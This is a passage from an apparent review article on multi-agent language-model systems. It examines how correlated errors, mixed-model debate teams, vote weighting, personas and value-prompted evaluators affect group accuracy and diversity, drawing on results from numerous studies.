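| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace | 349 | Same wrong option when both are wrong | 12.7% | 42.3% | Yes |
| Goel and colleagues | 130 | Agreement beyond chance | 0 | Varies with accuracy | Yes |
| Kohli | 9 from 7 families | Error correlation | 0 | 0.39 | Not tested |
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 5 | Error correlation | 0 | 0.20 | See next row |
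| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Error correlation | 0 | 0.56 | Yes, compared with the small models |

Kim and colleagues use a measure that includes only questions both models missed, so it can't show how often one could have corrected the other. Its chance level also treats every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by estimating how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question.

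Whether two models make the same mistakes can depend more on their capability than on who made them. On Helm, the statistical analysis by Kim and colleagues implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Coming from the same company added 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, however, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points and a shared company added 7. Goel and colleagues compared models only with similarly accurate models from other companies, and the overlap in mistakes still rose with accuracy.

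In the newer tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy but counted as only 1.4 opinions. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07, so adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of opinions from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the first three models alone scored 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group scored 71.3% and the same three models scored 68.0%.

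Wrong labels may explain part of the overlap in errors among strong models. A wrong label counts as an error for every model that gives the right answer, and such errors make up a larger share of a strong model's total because it makes few others. If models made independent errors on 8% of items and 2% of the labels were wrong, the measured correlation would be about 0.16. That is well below 0.56, though a higher rate of wrong labels would explain more.

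Even with this overlap, another model is usually less redundant than another copy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula, three copies would count as 1.1 independent opinions and three different models as 1.4. Chen also compared three models of similar ability with three answers from the best of them, and the three models together were 2.7 points more accurate on average.

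Whether two models belong to the same family does not reliably predict how similar their errors are. In *SynthAVE* (2026), error correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, which favours adding a model from a different family. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to a smaller Qwen model's.

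### Similar answers to open-ended requests

When a request has no right answer, researchers can't count shared errors, but they can compare the texts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 replies per request from each. Measured with sentence embeddings, the average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

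Randomly paired replies from the whole collection had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, so they would differ regardless of how varied the models were. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared replies that express different ideas in answer to the same request. Those replies had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so an average of 0.71 between two models' replies doesn't show that the models had the same idea.

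Some convergence remains after this correction. Pairs in the original data exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. Neither study collected human replies to the same requests, so it is unclear whether people's replies would have been more varied. The river result is still discouraging for a developer who wants F to bring new ideas to an open-ended conversation, because most of the models would open with the same idea.

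### Two agents against sixteen copies

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, report that two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen copies. They used three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven benchmarks. The two agents differed in both model and persona, so the result doesn't show what changing the model alone would do. They tested that separately:

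| What differs between agents | Agents needed to match sixteen copies by vote | Agents needed to match sixteen copies in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 8 | 12 |
| Model only | 4 | 4 |
| Model and persona | 2 | 2 |

Sixteen copies are also a weak baseline. Yang, Qu and colleagues observe that groups of copies stop improving at about four agents, so matching sixteen is not much harder than matching four. A mixed pair scored 67.7% and sixteen copies scored 65.3% by vote, but the score for sixteen copies is an average over three groups, each running on one of the models. If one model was much better than the others, sixteen copies of it might have beaten the pair, and a developer would normally copy the best model.

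They explain the gains by counting "effective channels", but they estimate this number from the similarity of the agents' texts, not from their errors. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the estimate tracked accuracy poorly. Giving debating copies of one model different personas raised the estimate from 1.20 to 1.35, while accuracy fell from 81.6% to 81.0%. Mixing models raised the estimate only to 1.25, but accuracy reached 83.3%.

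On other tasks, adding more copies can keep helping for longer. *AgentFugue* (2026) had up to eight copies of a larger model search the web for answers to hard questions while sharing what they found. Each agent's own accuracy levelled off at about five copies, but the group's combined answer kept improving. Agents that search separately can find different evidence even if they run on the same model.

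### Testing a candidate before adding it

A developer can test F on questions with known answers, taken from the task the group will actually do. The current group and F answer separately, and the developer counts where each is right. Suppose the results on 200 questions are:

| | F right | F wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Group right | 150 | 10 |
| Group wrong | 10 | 30 |

F and the group are both 80% accurate, and their errors correlate at about 0.69, but F is still right on a quarter of the questions that the group misses. Another candidate might score 82% by getting everything right that the group does, plus 4 more questions. It would be more accurate than F but could correct fewer of the group's mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) likewise considers how models' errors depend on one another, as well as how accurate the models are. The 10 questions in the top right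 corner, which the group gets right and F gets wrong, also matter because F could talk the group out of a right answer on them.

The developer should run the same test with one more copy of the current model. Its answers vary between attempts, so it will also get some of the group's 40 missed questions right. If the copy gets 8 right, F's 10 is little reason to change models. With only 40 questions, F's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%, so the test needs many questions that the group gets wrong.

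The format of the test can distort the result. If the real task has no answer options, the test shouldn't have any either, since lucky guesses would look like corrections. If the task is multiple choice, the developer should repeat each question with the options in a different order. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that a preference for certain answer letters can look like a shared pattern of errors, although most of the effect came from one very small model.

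For a contested question, such as who should receive a scarce organ, the developer can instead collect separate answers and check whether F's answer includes a relevant consideration that none of the copies' answers include. A person has to judge which considerations are relevant.

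## Debate teams made of different models

A debate among different models is worth running only if the models do better by reading one another's answers than by voting, and if they also outperform the team the developer would otherwise have built.

### The case for mixing models

Debate between different models is almost as old as multi-agent debate. In 2023 Justin Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and Mohit Bansal proposed ReConcile, a "round-table conference" in which different models try to reach a consensus. The models vote, and more confident answers get more weight. In a literature review three years later, Ferreira and colleagues describe differences between models as the most consistently supported explanation for debate's gains. ReConcile is one of the two works they cite for this.

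Weighting votes by confidence only works if confidence scores are comparable across models. Bertalanič and Fortuna recorded small models' self-reported confidence on GSM-Hard before any discussion. Ministral averaged 99.6 out of 100 when it was right and 95.0 when it was wrong, while Llama averaged 90.5 when it was right. In a team of the two, a typical wrong answer from Ministral would outweigh a typical right answer from Llama unless the developer first calibrated each model's scores.

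Zhang and colleagues make the broadest claim for mixing models, in a critique of debate later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. They found that debate rarely beat one agent told to reason step by step. They suspected the problem was that the debaters were copies of the same model, since people learn from a discussion partly because they know different things. Their remedy, Heter-MAD, keeps the debate procedure but picks a model at random from a pool to write each response.

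In the coat debate, C might answer £80 using one model in round one, then use a different model in round two. If C then switches to £75, the cause could be A's argument or the new model. Random selection can also give every agent the same model. With two equally likely models, three agents all start on the same one in a quarter of debates.

Zhang and colleagues report that Heter-MAD improved all five debate methods they tested. But debate on a single model was a weak baseline. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the debate method of Du and colleagues scored 74.7% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. One agent reasoning step by step scored 80.7%, and a vote over repeated step-by-step answers scored 82.1%. The vote beat debate on six of the seven benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could use voting, and lost only on competition mathematics, by 74.0% to 75.4%.

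Whether a mixed team does better also depends on which single-model team it is compared with. Random selection puts some weaker models on the mixed team, so that team can beat copies of a weak model and still lose to copies of the strongest one.

### Against the best single-model team

*M3MAD-Bench* includes this harder comparison. Its mixed teams had three agents, drawn from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The teams used three debate methods: standard debate, an adversarial version in which agents argue opposite sides, and a version in which each agent reasons differently.

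| Tests | Debate method | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Standard | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Text | Adversarial | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Text | Different ways of reasoning | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Images and text | Standard | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Images and text | Adversarial | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Images and text | Different ways of reasoning | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

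Four of the six mixed teams finished between the worst and best single-model teams, one tied with the best, and one beat it. All six finished much closer to the best than to the worst. Mixing models is therefore a sensible hedge for developers who can't find out in advance which model is best, but those who can would usually do at least as well with copies of that model.

The shortfall may be larger than the table shows. In the benchmark's main results, a team using only InternLM3 averages 70.6% on the same text datasets with the third method, 3.6 points above the figure the table lists as the best.

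The researchers also sorted 100 failed debates from the benchmark by hand. In 65 of them, agents reinforced one another's false assumptions, and in another 17 a right answer appeared but wasn't selected in the final step. Adding a different model can help with the first problem if it doesn't share the assumption, but it doesn't help with the second, which needs a better way of choosing among the answers.

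Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried mixed teams, with five agents on each of two models. They compared each team with the better of the two teams that had ten agents on one model:

| Models | Test | Mixed team, debate | Best single-model team, debate | Mixed team, self-correction | Best single-model team, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | GSM-Hard | 33.7% | 58.8% | 35.0% | 61.0% |
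| Qwen and Llama | MMLU-Hard | 48.3% | 60.7% | 51.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama and Ministral | GSM-Hard | 62.0% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama and Ministral | MMLU-Hard | 48.0% | 62.0% | 54.5% | 65.3% |

The mixed team did worse in six of the eight comparisons, three in debate and three in self-correction. Self-correction involves no conversation, so much of the loss comes from giving half the team's places to a weaker model.

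The first row is suspicious. The mixed team scored 33.7% in debate, lower than both ten Llamas (39.3%) and ten Qwens. Before any discussion, at least one of its ten agents was right on only 19.3% of the problems, compared with 39.7% for ten Qwens and 45.3% for ten Llamas. A team with five of each shouldn't do so much worse than either. The mixed team may have had harder problems, or something may have gone wrong in the run. Either way, conversation can't have caused this gap, because it existed before the agents talked.

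Debate removed right answers on MMLU-Hard. The share of questions on which at least one agent was right fell from 74.7% to 65.0% when Qwen and Llama debated, but rose to 81.3% when they corrected their own answers instead. The pairing of Llama and Ministral showed the same pattern. By the last round, between 65% and 85% of agents in the mixed teams gave the answer that had been most common among their peers, about the same as in most of the single-model teams.

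The exception is Llama with Ministral on GSM-Hard. The pair scored 62.0%, which was 22.7 points above the better single-model debate team and 12 points above the pair's own score from self-correction. At least one agent was right on 54% of the problems at the start and on 67% at the end, so the agents reached some right answers that none of them had started with. When Ministral agents debated each other, they had abandoned right answers 70% of the time. They may have found Llama's explanations easier to use, although nobody tested that. The gain is too large to dismiss as noise on 100 problems, but it comes from a single run, and the same pair did worse than Ministral alone on the other test.

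### When the newcomer is weaker or stronger

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, varied the mix one agent at a time. They used three models of very different ability. On MMLU, one agent scored 82.6% with GPT-4o-mini, 55.6% with Llama-3.1-8B and 34.0% with Mistral-7B. Teams of three debated for two rounds, and the researchers compared the majority answer before and after. Each team answered five random samples of 100 questions per test. The teams below show what happens when one agent changes:

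| Team | Common-sense questions | MMLU exam questions | School word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Two Llama, one GPT | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
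| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Replacing one of three Llamas with the weaker Mistral roughly doubled the loss from debate on every test. Replacing one with GPT instead turned a loss into a gain on two tests and made the loss smaller on the third. Two GPT agents did slightly worse after talking to a Mistral, even though they could have outvoted it. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, but the direction is consistent.

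A stronger newcomer can improve a group's score and still do better alone. Two Llamas and a GPT finished at 68.0% on the exam questions, while a single GPT agent got 82.6%. If F is much better than the group it joins, the developer should ask F alone.

Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of 21 cases across all seven mixed teams and all three tests, and in 6 of 9 cases among teams of copies of one model. These proportions are nearly the same, so mixing models doesn't seem to make debate harmful by itself, and the ability of the added model matters more.

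Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents. Most agents that started wrong stayed wrong. In both rounds, more agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was more likely to give up a right answer the fewer teammates shared it. Agents were also more likely to give up right answers in the second round than in the first.

Counting changed answers can make agents look more gullible than they are, because a good model has more right answers to lose. If 80 of 100 answers start right, and agents abandon 10% of the right answers and correct 30% of the wrong ones, the team loses eight right answers and gains six. The team gets worse even though its agents are three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

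Wynn and colleagues rewrote the prompts to promise agents a reward for each correct answer and none for agreement. The agents still gave up correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

### Against a vote by the same models

None of the comparisons so far shows whether the mixed team needed to talk. Ferreira and colleagues tested this directly, with more teams than anyone else. They sorted 19 small open-weight models by how well each did alone into strong (85% or better), middling (60% to 85%) and weak. They then built 80 teams of three, eight for each of the ten possible combinations of strengths. No team had two models of the same generation from the same company.

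Each team debated for three rounds and was compared with a vote among nine separate answers, three from each model, on the same budget. The tests were arithmetic, school word problems, exam questions and common-sense questions, with 100 of each.

Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote averaged 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). Debate scored higher in only 83 of the 320 pairings of team and test, and ties were common enough that the median difference was zero. A second run on new questions gave almost the same result, with debate 0.93 points lower. By test, debate scored lower than the vote by 1.45 points on arithmetic, 1.10 on word problems and 1.61 on common-sense questions, and the two methods tied on exam questions.

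The members' ability explained a team's accuracy better than the variety of its models did. In debate, teams of three strong models scored 93.7%, teams of three middling models 87.0%, and teams of three weak models 75.6%. In 19 cases on the knowledge tests, however, a team of weak or middling models scored at least 10 points higher than its best member did alone. Voting produced a larger average gain in those cases (16.4 points) than debate did (13.5 points).

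Some of that improvement may have little to do with combining knowledge. One of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 17% alone on four-option exam questions, where guessing would give 25%, probably because the scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong. A team can make up for one member's unreadable answer because other members also answer.

Ferreira and colleagues also followed ten of the mixed teams round by round. As the first section reported, nearly all the benefit came with the first exchange. The tests differed in what happened next:

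| Test | Before discussion | After one exchange | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 93.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Word problems | 91.7% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Exam questions | 74.1% | 76.4% | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| Common-sense questions | 79.2% | 81.0% | 79.6% | 78.6% |

On common-sense questions, the teams did slightly worse after four exchanges than with no discussion. The weakest teams gained most from the first exchange, rising from 61.5% to 74.2%, but lost some of that gain in later exchanges. A developer who wants a mixed team to talk should probably stop it after one exchange. The table doesn't include a vote with the same computing budget, so even the gain from the first exchange doesn't show that talking was the best use of the computation.

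### Correcting more majorities and still losing

In the same study, mixed teams overturned a wrong first-round majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. This seems to contradict the loss to voting, and it might suggest that different models are good at persuading one another to correct mistakes.

The rate covers only questions on which the majority started wrong, and most majorities started right. At the average scores of the ten teams above, the first-round majority would be right on 846 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 154. Correcting 63.7% of the wrong ones would gain 98. But those teams averaged 87.4% after three rounds, or 874 questions, so they must have lost about 70 they had right at first. This calculation is rough, since the 63.7% may come from a wider set of teams, but it shows how a high correction rate can produce a net gain of only 28 questions.

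The matched-budget vote also corrects first-round mistakes, because it adds six more independent answers. Debate therefore has to improve on a majority vote of nine answers, but in these experiments it improved only on the first-round majority of three.

The gap between 63.7% and 42.9% is hard to interpret because mixed and same-model teams start with wrong majorities on different questions. Suppose F's model can do the coat sum and C's model can't. A team with two agents on C's model and one on F's starts with a wrong majority, but one agent has the right answer. Three agents on F's model would all start right, so the question wouldn't count among their wrong majorities. Three on C's model would all start wrong, with nobody to correct them. The wrong majorities in mixed teams therefore include many that are easier to overturn, and some of the gap would remain even if mixed teams were no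 better at arguing. Ferreira and colleagues don't report how many majorities each percentage is based on, so it is also hard to say how precise the percentages are.

### Two copies and one outsider

Another set of teams comes closer to adding F to a group of copies. Each team had two agents on one model and a third on another, so the pair could outvote the third. Ferreira and colleagues tested 15 pairs of models, once with two agents on the stronger model and once with two on the weaker. They also built five-agent teams from four models, with two agents on one of the models.

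| Team | Debate | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.04 |
| Two of the stronger model, one of the weaker | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.68 |
| Two of the weaker model, one of the stronger | 79.8% | 81.4% | −1.63 (could be chance) |
| Four models, strongest doubled | 91.9% | 91.8% | +0.04 (could be chance) |
| Four models, weakest doubled | 90.5% | 90.0% | +0.56 (could be chance) |

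The paper doesn't report how often the outsider won the pair over, but the scores suggest that a stronger model didn't reliably prevail when outnumbered. In the vote, teams with two strong agents scored 4.3 points higher than teams with one. If discussion let the better model prevail even when outnumbered, debate should have removed most of this gap, but it was still 3.2 points. The gap shrank because debate lowered the scores of teams with two strong agents more than those of teams with a strong outsider, which did no better than their own vote.

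The teams of five did better. On exam questions, those with two copies of the weakest model beat the vote by 2.8 points, the study's clearest result in favor of mixed debate. But this was one of 20 comparisons across team types and tests, so it would be worth replicating before anyone builds on it.

A developer who knows how good each model is can give the stronger outsider more weight without any discussion. One way is to set each agent's weight to

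*weight* = log[*p*(*K* − 1) / (1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the model's accuracy and *K* is the number of options. On a question with five options, an outsider that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 2.77. Two copies that are right 40% of the time get 0.98 each, or 1.96 together, so the outsider wins. An agent that only guesses has *p* = 1/*K* and gets a weight of zero.

The *K* − 1 is important because a simpler formula without it, log[*p* / (1 − *p*)], gives a negative weight to any model below 50%. An agent that is right 40% of the time would then count against its own answer, even though it does twice as well as guessing. The vote lost its lead over debate with the simpler formula, but with the correct one it led by 1.11 points for the teams of three and by 0.51 for the teams of five, where a plain vote had only tied. Weighting each vote directly by accuracy gave a lead of 1.35 points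 for the teams of three, which held on new questions. These weights come from tests with known answers, so they don't help with questions that have no agreed answer.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies mostly give different results because they compare mixed debate with different things.

| Mixed debate compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| Debate on a single model | Zhang and colleagues: all five debate methods improved |
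| Debate on the best single model | *M3MAD-Bench*: better in one of six averages, with one tie; Bertalanič and Fortuna: better in one of four |
| The same agents' vote before discussion | Wynn and colleagues: worse in 15 of 21 cases; Ferreira and colleagues: 2.8 points better after three rounds |
| A matched-budget vote by the same models | Ferreira and colleagues: 1.04 points worse for three models, no clear difference for four |

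These results are compatible except in the third row. Wynn and colleagues found that discussion usually made mixed teams worse, and that agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Ferreira and colleagues found that discussion improved mixed teams, and that helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly two to one. The choice of test can't fully explain this disagreement, because both studies used the same exam questions, common-sense questions and word problems. On these tests, the ten teams that Ferreira and colleagues followed gained 2.7, 0.4 and 2.3 points, respectively, over three rounds.

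The two studies used different models, and most of those in the later study were newer. Differences in software may also have affected the results. Both studies had three copies of Mistral-7B debate exam questions, using slightly different versions of the model. One copy alone scored 34% in the first study and 40% in the second. After debate, the copies scored 24% in the first study, which is what guessing would give, and 60% in the second. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a program that takes the first answer in a response can pick up a peer's answer that the agent was only quoting, so they scored the last answer each agent stated. Nobody has shown that this problem affected the earlier study, but a 36-point gap between similar teams is a reason to distrust small differences between papers.

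A wide gap in ability between team members isn't the main danger. In the results of Ferreira and colleagues, teams of two strong models and a weak one scored 0.59 points below the vote, a difference that could be chance. Teams of two middling models and a weak one scored 2.19 points below it, although their members were closer in ability. Only teams of three strong models beat the vote, by 0.44 points. One possible explanation is that the majority has to be good enough to recognise a bad argument. The results in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* fit this, since Mistral lowered the score of two Llamas by 8.2 points on exam questions and that of two GPTs by only 2.0.

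How much discussion helps also depends on the kind of question. In both studies, it worked poorly on common-sense questions. All seven mixed teams of Wynn and colleagues got worse on them, and the teams in the other study lost their early gain as the discussion went on. These questions often involve no calculation that an agent can check, so it has little to go on beyond its peers' answers. Discussion raised accuracy by almost 6 points on arithmetic, which can be checked. But a vote with the same budget did better on arithmetic too, so discussion was not the better use of that budget even when agents could check each other's arguments.

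All of this evidence comes from small or older models. ReConcile dates from 2023. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two Llama models, all released in 2024. The mixed teams in *M3MAD-Bench* and *The Cost of Consensus* used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and two of the three models in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* were that size. Ferreira and colleagues mostly used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer in their mixed teams. They chose small models because leading models score so highly on these tests that debate can improve little.

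There are some signs that stronger models would behave differently, including the small win for all-strong teams. Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran ten copies of Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The copies changed between 2% and 6% of their answers per round, compared with 20% to 70% for the older models. On MMLU-Hard they scored 90% in debate, against 86% for a vote before discussion and 87% for self-correction, though this was one test of 100 questions. Such agents would probably be harder for a different model to mislead or correct, but nobody in these studies added one to test this.

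## Different prompts and personas on the same model

Giving F the persona of a meticulous accountant takes only one more sentence in its prompt, which is much less work than running F on another model. Whether the persona makes F useful depends on how much that sentence can change F's behavior.

### What a persona can and cannot change

A persona changes how likely a model is to give certain answers, but not what it has learned. In the coat debate, A and B reached £75 while C, D and E, using the same model, reached £80, so the model can do the sum but often skips steps. An accountant persona might make F write out each step and reach £75 more often, but it couldn't supply a treaty date that the model never learned, and neither could any other persona.

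If we treat the persona as one more text that multiplies each concept's weight in Estornell and Liu's formula, how likely the right concept becomes still depends on the starting odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the persona favours the right concept by a factor of four. If the odds start at 4 to 1 against that concept, they become even. If they start at 1,000 to 1 against, they fall only to 250 to 1 against.

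A persona can do more on a contested question, where one agent can argue for the youngest patients and another for those who have waited longest. The model can probably produce both arguments already, and the prompts determine which one each agent emphasises. But the persona remains a sentence or two at the top of a prompt, while the other agents' messages accumulate below it every round.

### Fifty personas on 23 small models

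Ferreira and colleagues tested 50 deliberately strange personas on 23 small models. These included a Soviet-era bureaucrat who wants everything in triplicate, a forensic pathologist who works backward from what went wrong to find the cause of death, and a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Teams of three debated for three rounds, and the researchers compared them with teams of the same model without personas.

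To choose the teams, they measured how different the personas were to the model that had to play them. They gave the model each persona's description and averaged the numbers in its final layer, which produced one list of numbers per persona. Two lists have a similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A team's diversity score is the determinant of its table of similarities. For three personas that are all equally similar, with similarity *s*, this is

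*diversity score* = 1 − 3*s*² + 2*s*³

The score is 1 when *s* is 0, 0.5 when *s* is 0.5, and 0.028 when *s* is 0.9. Fifty personas make 19,600 possible trios. For each model, the researchers ranked all the trios and tested 11 of them, from the most alike to the most different.

| Test | Debate without personas | Change with near-identical personas | Change with the most different personas |
|---|---|---|---|
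| School word problems | 91.2% | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| Exam questions | 76.5% | −4.2 points | −1.3 points |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 78.3% | −7.3 points | −4.4 points |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims supported) | 55.6% | −7.1 points | −3.8 points |

Giving the agents personas lowered accuracy, even when the personas were nearly identical, but accuracy partly recovered as the personas became more different. On common-sense questions, a single agent without a persona scored 72.6% and a team with the most different personas scored 73.9%, so even those personas removed most of the team's gain from debating.

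With the most different personas, 19 of the 23 models did worse on common-sense questions than without personas, and three did better. Ministral-3-8B fell from 72% to 39%, but the other models still lost an average of 3.1 points. The biography result is less certain because a judge model from Google gave persona teams clearly lower scores, while the scores from two OpenAI judge models showed no loss.

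More varied personas also didn't make the agents disagree more. Within each model, first-round disagreement had almost no relation to the team's diversity score (average rank correlation −0.01). The bureaucrat and the Zen master can sound very different and still choose the same option, so giving F a persona may not lead it to a new answer.

Ferreira and colleagues call the loss a "persona tax" and suggest that playing any character uses capacity that a small model needs for the question. More capable models did lose less, and the length of a persona's description explained under 9% of the variation in the loss. But the loss varied by 21 points across personas, which is hard to reconcile with a roughly equal loss for every character. Some of the characters may just be bad instructions for an exam. One was an infant who could not yet speak, and another always argued against the majority.

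Comparing the teams is also complicated because they differ in their characters as well as their diversity scores. The near-identical trios were made up of characters who judge everything by a single measure, and such characters may do badly on common-sense questions regardless of their teammates.

The researchers think varied personas do less harm because their errors are less alike, so a vote can remove more of those errors. But the more varied teams did not disagree more in the first round, as they should have if this explanation were correct.

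None of this tests F's accountant directly. Ferreira and colleagues also wrote 50 ordinary professional personas, such as a meticulous analyst, but used them only for early calibration. Du and colleagues saw a small gain from personas of that kind on one set of exam questions. Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the newer study, scored 91% on common-sense questions and 87% on exam questions with its most different personas, compared with 89% and 83% for a vote with the same budget. This result covers only one model and 100 questions per test, but it is a reason not to assume that personas reduce leading models' accuracy by the same amount.

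### Getting varied answers without a persona

A developer can also vary the agents' temperatures. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with votes among independent answers, generated either all at a temperature of 1.0 or at temperatures spread between 0.5 and 1.0. Varying the temperature changed average accuracy by less than half a point, which could be due to chance.

The persona experiment has a flaw, which is that the persona teams ran at a temperature of 1.0 while the debates without personas used the spread of temperatures. If temperature matters as little in debate as it does in voting, this difference can't explain losses of 4 to 7 points.

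Another method is to draw more answers than the debate needs and keep the most varied. Zhu and colleagues drew ten answers from one model, then had five agents debate from a set of five chosen to include as many distinct answers as possible. The share of questions with at least one right answer at the start rose from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

The debates improved much less than these figures suggest:

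| Model | Test | Ordinary debate | Vote on five first answers | Debate from varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | School word problems | 84.7% | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Common-sense questions | 72.7% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Exam questions (full MMLU) | 72.7% | 76.4% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School word problems | 85.0% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Common-sense questions | 68.8% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
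| Llama-3.1-8B | Exam questions (full MMLU) | 68.0% | 71.1% | 68.7% |

Debate that started from varied answers beat ordinary debate in all six rows but beat the vote in only three. It also generated 30 answers per question (ten candidates, then four rounds of revision by five agents), while the vote used five. A vote among 30 answers, or even among the ten candidates, would have been a fairer test.

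The selection can also throw away useful information. Suppose six of the ten answers to the coat problem are £75 and the other four are £80, £100, £60 and £85. A vote would choose £75. The selection keeps one of each, so the debate starts with five answers and no sign that £75 was the most common.

Zhu and colleagues prove that their selection makes success more likely, assuming that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of distinct starting answers rises. The coat example shows how that assumption could fail. In their own data, the correlation between the variety of first answers and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. With more than 26,000 debates, these correlations are statistically significant, but variety accounts for less than 1% of the differences in gain.

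### Seven sets of values, on one model or several

When a question has no right answer, a developer may want F to represent a point of view that the other agents would neglect. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, tested how well prompts do this by keeping the assigned values fixed and changing the underlying models.

In each simulated policy deliberation, three advocate agents each argued for a different option, criticised the other two and defended their own. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the options. Sela prompted each evaluator to prioritise a value such as security, practicality, simplicity or performance. In one condition, every agent ran on Mistral-7B. In the other, the seven evaluators ran on seven different models of similar size, and the three advocates also ran on different models. Sela ran 120 deliberations in all, half on child welfare and half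 on housing.

The main measure, first-choice concentration, is 0 if the evaluators' first choices are spread evenly over the three options and 100% if they all agree:

*concentration* = (*votes for the most popular option* − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

| Question | Concentration, one model | Concentration, several models | Average votes for the most popular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 5.6 → 4.5 of 7 |
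| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 4.5 → 3.4 of 7 |

When deliberations used several models instead of one, about one more evaluator in every seven departed from the most popular choice. This changed the housing results considerably. Public housing won 23 of 25 deliberations on one model but only 12 of 35 on several, where rent control won 15, deregulation won 3 and 5 were tied. On child welfare, an intensive family support programme won all 25 deliberations on one model and 32 of 35 on several. It offered families more help than the other options, so evaluators with different values could reasonably agree on it.

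The evaluators never saw one another's rankings, so they couldn't conform. The study therefore shows that a mixed group shares less bias, but it doesn't test whether the members would hold their positions in conversation. The advocates' arguments, which all the evaluators read, could still have swayed them. Sela attributes much of the remaining agreement to those arguments, because rewriting the child-welfare options to sound more balanced made no difference. But the models may have preferred the family-support programme regardless of the arguments. Having evaluators rank the options without reading a debate would help separate the two explanations.

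The two conditions also differ in more than the number of models. Sela matched each model to a role by testing how often the model used words associated with that role's value, whereas Mistral had to play every role in the single-model condition. The advocates' models also changed, so the evaluators in the two conditions read different debates. Mistral was the only model tested alone, so copies of another model might have agreed less.

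The agents may have disagreed more without representing their values better. Three of the seven evaluators were assigned the same value, security, but often behaved differently. One of them, which ran on a Qwen coding model, frequently drifted into arguing about performance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned value. By this measure, only about half of the expected conflicts between values had faithful reasoning on both sides. Sela didn't score the single-model evaluators this way, so we can't tell whether the mixed group was more faithful or just more varied.

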